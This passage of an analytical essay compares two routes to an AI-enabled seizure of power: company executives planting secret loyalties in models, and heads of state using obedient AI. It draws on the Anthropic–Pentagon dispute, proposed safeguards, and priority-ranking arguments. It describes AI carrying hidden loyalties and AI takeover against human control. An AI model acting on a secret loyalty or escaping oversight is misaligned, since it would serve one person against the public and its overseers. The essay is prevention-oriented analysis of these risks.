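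The dispute arguably also shows that the company had leverage. The department negotiated for about three months over the wording of a contract, which suggests that it badly wanted Claude. The California court noted that threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Immediately after the ban, the department kept pursuing a deal, saying "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing how it might use Claude Mythos. President Trump objected that a company was trying to dictate how the military fights. Whether or not one shares his view of Anthropic, it is understandable that an elected government would dislike depending on a supplier that sets conditions.

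But this leverage was only the ability to withhold a product. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. A chief executive in that position can cause problems for a government but is far from commanding its army. The state-power reading therefore fits the facts better, at least for an open conflict between a company and a state.

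The dispute is much less informative about a hidden conflict, because a government that can ruin a supplier financially may still be unable to tell whom the supplier's models obey. Officials knew about Anthropic's restrictions because Anthropic told them. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in his models would have good reason to accept "all lawful uses" without argument, since he would want the military to adopt them as widely as possible. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which helped Anthropic's case but offers little reassurance about military AI in general.

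Anthropic also had legal support that a plotter wouldn't get. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of court filings includes supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. They were defending a company's right to say no to the government, and presumably few of them would defend an executive whom the government had caught tampering with the army's AI.

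### A power to block training

In a November essay, nine months after the ban, Amodei called for legislation that would let the government block risky training at companies like his. This goes further than inspection because the government could act before a dangerous model existed. For the insider route, the benefit would depend on what counted as risky. A training run can look safe to someone checking for biological weapons even though an executive has tampered with the data.

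*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei had already acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation sometimes attracts this charge.

The accusation matters here even to someone who trusts Amodei's motives. If only the richest companies could afford the required tests and delays, regulation meant to restrain company leaders might leave fewer developers at the frontier, and those that remained would have fewer rivals able to check them. Applying the requirements only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though it could still discourage companies from trying to catch up.

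Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposes a system of government approval and would prefer to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports his view that fear of AI is becoming a panic. Liability may work well for ordinary defects, but it is a poor defence against a coup. An AI's secret loyalty to a plotter does no damage that anyone could sue over until the plotter uses it, and a plotter who succeeds will have little to fear from the courts.

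A power to block training has the opposite weakness. An administration could use it to stop a company that had criticised the president while letting a friendlier rival continue. This concern is not just theoretical, since Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The power would be safer if the law set narrow criteria for using it and let companies quickly challenge a decision before a judge, but those protections would also slow the government in a real emergency.

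### Safeguards against both routes

Some measures avoid much of the trade-off because they would restrain whoever controls the AI. Forethought and 80,000 Hours recommend all of those in the table, and Kastner supports versions of several.

| Safeguard | Effect on company insiders | Effect on heads of state and officials |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup | Refuses to plant secret loyalties in later models | Refuses illegal orders to soldiers' replacements |
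| Independent audits of models | Could reveal a loyalty to an executive | Could reveal that government AI puts one official above the law |
| Access to the best AI for several institutions | Ends the company's exclusive access | Gives legislators and auditors AI as good as the president's |
| Disclosure of what internal models can do | Makes it harder to hide a capability | Tells the legislature and public what the government could obtain |
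| Security that also applies to senior staff | Stops executives from using unrestricted models in secret | Makes it harder for an official to get such a model through a contact at the company |

Kastner would also require companies' internal models to follow the same published rules as their other models. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand all of a company's monitoring, so that nobody could work out how to switch all of it off.

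In the Anthropic dispute, the department asked only for lawful uses, so a law-abiding AI system would have done everything the department wanted. Such a system could refuse to help dissolve a legislature and still help with the kind of mass recording that Amodei thinks is probably constitutional. It would also offer little protection against a president who got the law changed first. These gaps are one reason to add specific rules against helping anyone seize power, as Forethought proposes.

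Giving more institutions access also creates more places from which somebody could steal or misuse a dangerous system. 80,000 Hours thinks wider access needn't increase the risk of catastrophic misuse if the models have good enough safeguards, and would limit the most dangerous systems to trusted bodies such as Congress and outside auditors.

Somebody powerful might remove any of these safeguards if it became inconvenient. Forethought acknowledges that a leader could remove many of them on the way to taking power, but thinks that government oversight and technically enforced terms of service can't be removed unilaterally. That depends on the leader. A president might be able to dismiss a government inspector whom a chief executive couldn't, and the company that built a model can retrain it to drop limits that a president couldn't easily remove. Having both protections is therefore safer than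 relying on one.

Anthropic's two restrictions would have been harder to ignore if they had been enforced technically rather than by contract. But Hegseth and the appeals court's majority feared a model that would refuse orders in the middle of an operation, and a government with that fear could buy from another company. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the limits into law. If it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI, for example, "all lawful uses" would exclude such surveillance whichever company supplied the model, and neither a chief executive nor a president could change the rule alone.

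## How the measure of importance changes the ranking

Two people could agree on the probability of every route and still disagree about which to work on first. Suppose both think a president is more likely than a chief executive to seize power. One puts presidents first for that reason, while the other puts chief executives first, thinking that one would do more damage or that hardly anyone is trying to stop one. They mean different things by "important", so better forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

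### The measures in use

| Source | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Likelihood | Possible coup-makers |
| Amodei | Severity, by his own description | States and companies |
| Formation Research | Neglect by AI safety researchers | Routes to a seizure of power |
| Longview Philanthropy | Stakes, and how far grants could help | Governments and companies |
| Filan | Importance, with and without neglect | Coups, AI takeover and terrorism |
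| 80,000 Hours | Scale, neglectedness and solvability | Extreme power concentration and other world problems |

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups were perhaps second to AI takeover in importance, but he thought extra effort on coups would do more good because far fewer people work on them. He also ranked coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed bioweapons, though he hadn't compared the two in depth. He argued that few people want to kill everyone and nearly all powerful people want to stop those who do, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default.

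In its profile, 80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating. It considers the potential scale very large and the problem badly neglected. In September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It is much less sure how solvable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it. It still advises most people only to keep the danger in mind, since clumsy work could backfire, but thinks that working on the problem is probably the best option for anyone well placed to do so.

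Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that extreme power concentration could be a hundredth as important as human extinction and still be a competitive choice of problem to work on, because it is so neglected. The reasoning depends on diminishing returns, since the first researchers can take the most promising projects and later ones get what is left. In a common simplified model, the value of one more worker is proportional to a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. A problem with a hundredth of the importance and a hundredth of the workers would be an equally good choice if it were just as solvable.

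Both priority ratings apply to the problem as a whole, so neither shows whether company leaders should rank above heads of state. To rank the routes this way, someone would have to estimate the same quantities for each route separately.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. A severity of 1 is the worst outcome considered, and the share prevented is how much the same amount of extra work could prevent on each route.

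| | Insider route | State-led route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 10% |
| Severity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability × severity | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Share that extra work could prevent | 10% | 4% |
| Score | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The state-led route is more than three times as likely as the insider route, and it also ranks first if we multiply probability by severity. But the insider route has the higher score because extra work on it would prevent more of the expected harm. A forecaster could therefore rank the state-led route first, while a funder using the same table could choose the insider route.

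If extra work could prevent 8% of state-led seizures instead of 4%, that route would score 0.004 and rank first. The two routes would tie at 6%. Nobody can estimate these shares to within a few percentage points, so estimation errors can reverse a ranking of this kind even when the probabilities are right.

The score also assumes that work on one route doesn't affect the risk from the other. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours a possible exception, in which a well-meaning company secretly builds its AI so that the company can switch it off if a government uses it to seize power. Audits that removed every hidden loyalty would also remove that protection. In the invented example, work on the insider route prevents 0.3 percentage points of risk at severity 1. If that work also raised the probability of a state-led seizure from 10% to 10.6%, the added harm would cancel the benefit.

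Timing also complicates the choice. Hadshar sees some reason to start with whatever is likely to happen first, because a world close to today's is easier to predict and because there may be plenty of AI labour to help solve later problems. Davidson said in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution that the AI systems of 2025 could already worsen democratic backsliding through surveillance and online monitoring, whereas secret loyalties more or less require AI that does most AI research. That favours early work on the state-led route, unless safeguards against secret loyalties take so long to build that work on them has to start now.

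### What kind of person would rule

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian. A coup would therefore tend to produce a worse ruler than choosing someone at random. Heirs to a throne don't go through the same selection, and voters can at least reject a candidate they distrust.

He also argued that rulers who share power tend to settle on more ethical policies than any of them would choose alone. They can also bargain, so if one cares most about the environment and another about a grand project in space, both might get nearly everything they want.

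Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers a reply to the argument about selection. People with these traits often harm others to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less to gain from cruelty. The 80,000 Hours profile makes a similar point about repression, which autocrats use partly to protect their position. The profile treats this as little reassurance, since spite and fanaticism would remain, and a secure ruler would also have no practical reason to keep treating people well.

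The argument about selection applies to both executives and presidents who seize power. It may be slightly stronger for an executive who plants secret loyalties, because he has to deceive his colleagues for a long time, while a president can drift towards autocracy with his supporters' approval. An existing autocrat who uses AI to entrench himself doesn't need to stage a new coup, so his decision to entrench himself is weaker evidence about his character, although he may have needed to be ruthless to gain power.

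Davidson compared executives and heads of state directly on competence, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he expected coups by the heads of AI companies to be more competent than coups by heads of state. He thinks people underrate competence, which matters a great deal in a pandemic or a war. AI advice could make any ruler more competent, but only if they listened to it, and they might prefer systems that flattered them.

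If Davidson is right that executives would be more competent rulers, a coup by one would be less harmful in that respect. But competence helps only if the ruler's goals are tolerable, since a capable ruler would carry out cruel goals more effectively. Davidson also put a lot of weight on whether a ruler would let people with different values flourish, and he didn't say that executives would be better at this.

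The number of rulers matters too. Davidson thought that ten people in charge would be much better than one, though still very bad, because they would have to compromise and would be less strongly selected for psychopathy. By this measure, the insider route could lead to a worse outcome, since an executive with secretly loyal AI might need nobody else, while a president usually starts with a party and a cabinet. That difference might not last, because Forethought warns that after a coup, a leader could replace even his closest allies with AI.

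### Whether a coup would spread

A coup in the country that leads in AI could be far more harmful than one elsewhere, because its leaders might go on to dominate the world, possibly without conquering anyone. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that his colleague William MacAskill had suggested one way this could happen. Nearly all of the sun's energy misses the Earth, and the first country to capture it could end up with more than 99.99% of world production. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, an early lead in space might not last, since latecomers might spend the time developing faster spacecraft.

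The danger to other countries depends mainly on which country is taken over, not on the plotter's job. An American president and the head of an American AI company would be taking over the same state, so the danger would be roughly equal. But most heads of state govern countries with no frontier AI developer, and a coup there would probably be a disaster only for that country. Insiders, by definition, work at frontier developers. The average insider coup would therefore threaten more people than the average state-led coup, even if the worst cases were equally bad.

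That would be one reason to give the state-led route a lower severity, as the invented example does. Someone who counted only coups in the leading AI country would have to raise the severity, but also lower the probability, because most of the world's presidents and generals would no longer count.

The same distinction helps explain Davidson's views on AI takeover. In the Forethought essay, he leans towards thinking that a human who took over the world would be worse than an AI that did. He argues that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, and that people are more prone to sadism and revenge. An AI that seized power would have failed to accept human control, but it might still have fairly good values. He admits that future systems may get much more training in completing tasks than in being kind, which would weaken this argument.

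Yet he ranks coups below AI takeover in importance. These views are compatible if many coups would stop at one country's borders. Someone who thought human takeover was only a tenth as bad as AI takeover would have reason to reject a safeguard that lowered the risk of human takeover by ten percentage points but raised the risk of AI takeover by more than one.

### How long a regime could last

Past dictatorships have fallen partly because of rival states. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long, visible competition with states run differently. A ruler of the whole world would face no such competition. Dictators also die, but the 80,000 Hours profile suggests that a government of AI systems could keep pursuing a dead leader's goals. If several powers survived, AI might be able to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the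 world between them.

Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and expects changes that nobody has imagined. She would still want to prevent a regime that lasted only ten or a hundred years. Extinction is certainly irreversible, but many forms of AI takeover would leave people alive, and she thinks researchers often exaggerate how permanent those would be.

An executive and a president could use the same methods to stay in power once they had it. Permanence distinguishes both from existing autocrats, who already hold power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have absolute control today, because many soldiers would refuse a truly terrible order and the party has to keep workers reasonably content. Obedient AI could remove both limits. Wiblin thought generals and other senior party members might resist this, since it could leave them powerless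 too.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson described a future in which the United States avoids a coup but China remains a dictatorship indefinitely. That outcome wouldn't require a secret loyalty or a conquest. Someone who ranks the routes mainly by how permanent the result would be therefore has a good reason to put existing autocracies first, as Amodei does, even if a chief executive who took over the United States could eventually rule far more people.

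### Halting superintelligence

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile recommends law-following AI, audits, wider access and more transparency, but not a halt to the development of superintelligence. One reader objected that this left out the best option, arguing that a ban lasting until people knew how to make superintelligence safe would reduce the danger from executives, presidents and foreign governments alike. Hadshar replied that power might become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover less capable AI and begin fairly soon.

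The objection is strong, because a measure that works against everyone makes the order of the routes less important. But a halt would do most to prevent the insider scenarios that depend on one company's enormous lead, and less to stop a president who wanted a moderately capable robot army to obey him.

Continuing the invented example, suppose a halt would prevent half of the expected harm from insiders and a fifth of the expected harm from heads of state. It would prevent 0.015 plus 0.01, or 0.025, which is more than eight times the best score in the table, 0.003. Campaigners with the same resources would have to raise the chance of a halt by 12 percentage points to match that score. Supporters would add that a halt would make AI takeover less likely, which this calculation leaves out. But governments would probably have to enforce the halt, which would give officials more authority over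 AI developers.

### The risks of publishing a ranking

Publishing an analysis of who could seize power might make a seizure more likely. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that such work could give power-seekers ideas, provoke opposition from people who stand to gain, or start a scramble to take power before someone else does. A ranking could be especially easy to misuse. If researchers ranked chief executives first, for example, a president could cite the ranking to justify installing his own allies at AI companies.

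Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that nobody should publish a detailed and original guide to staging a coup with AI, and that public work should generally be more abstract. As a non-technical researcher, she doubts she would think of a clever technical method that the head of an AI company has missed. But she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI has missed, so she thinks she should perhaps be more careful about ideas of that kind.

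This caution is sensible, but it limits what readers can learn. The details that would help a plotter often also show how likely he is to succeed. The 80,000 Hours profile recommends work on audits and transparency partly because power-seekers would find that work harder to exploit than detailed accounts of the threats. If researchers follow that advice, the public will learn more about safeguards than about which route most needs them. A writer who declines to rank the routes in public may still have ranked them privately.

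Forethought accepted some of this risk when it described several paths to a coup. It argued that preparation had to begin at once, and that even powerful leaders should want strong protections because none of them can be sure of ending up in control. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people can often argue for safeguards without mentioning coups, for example by pointing to foreign spies inside AI companies. That works well for security and audits, but it is harder to explain why a legislature needs AI as good as the president's without saying that it might have to restrain the president.
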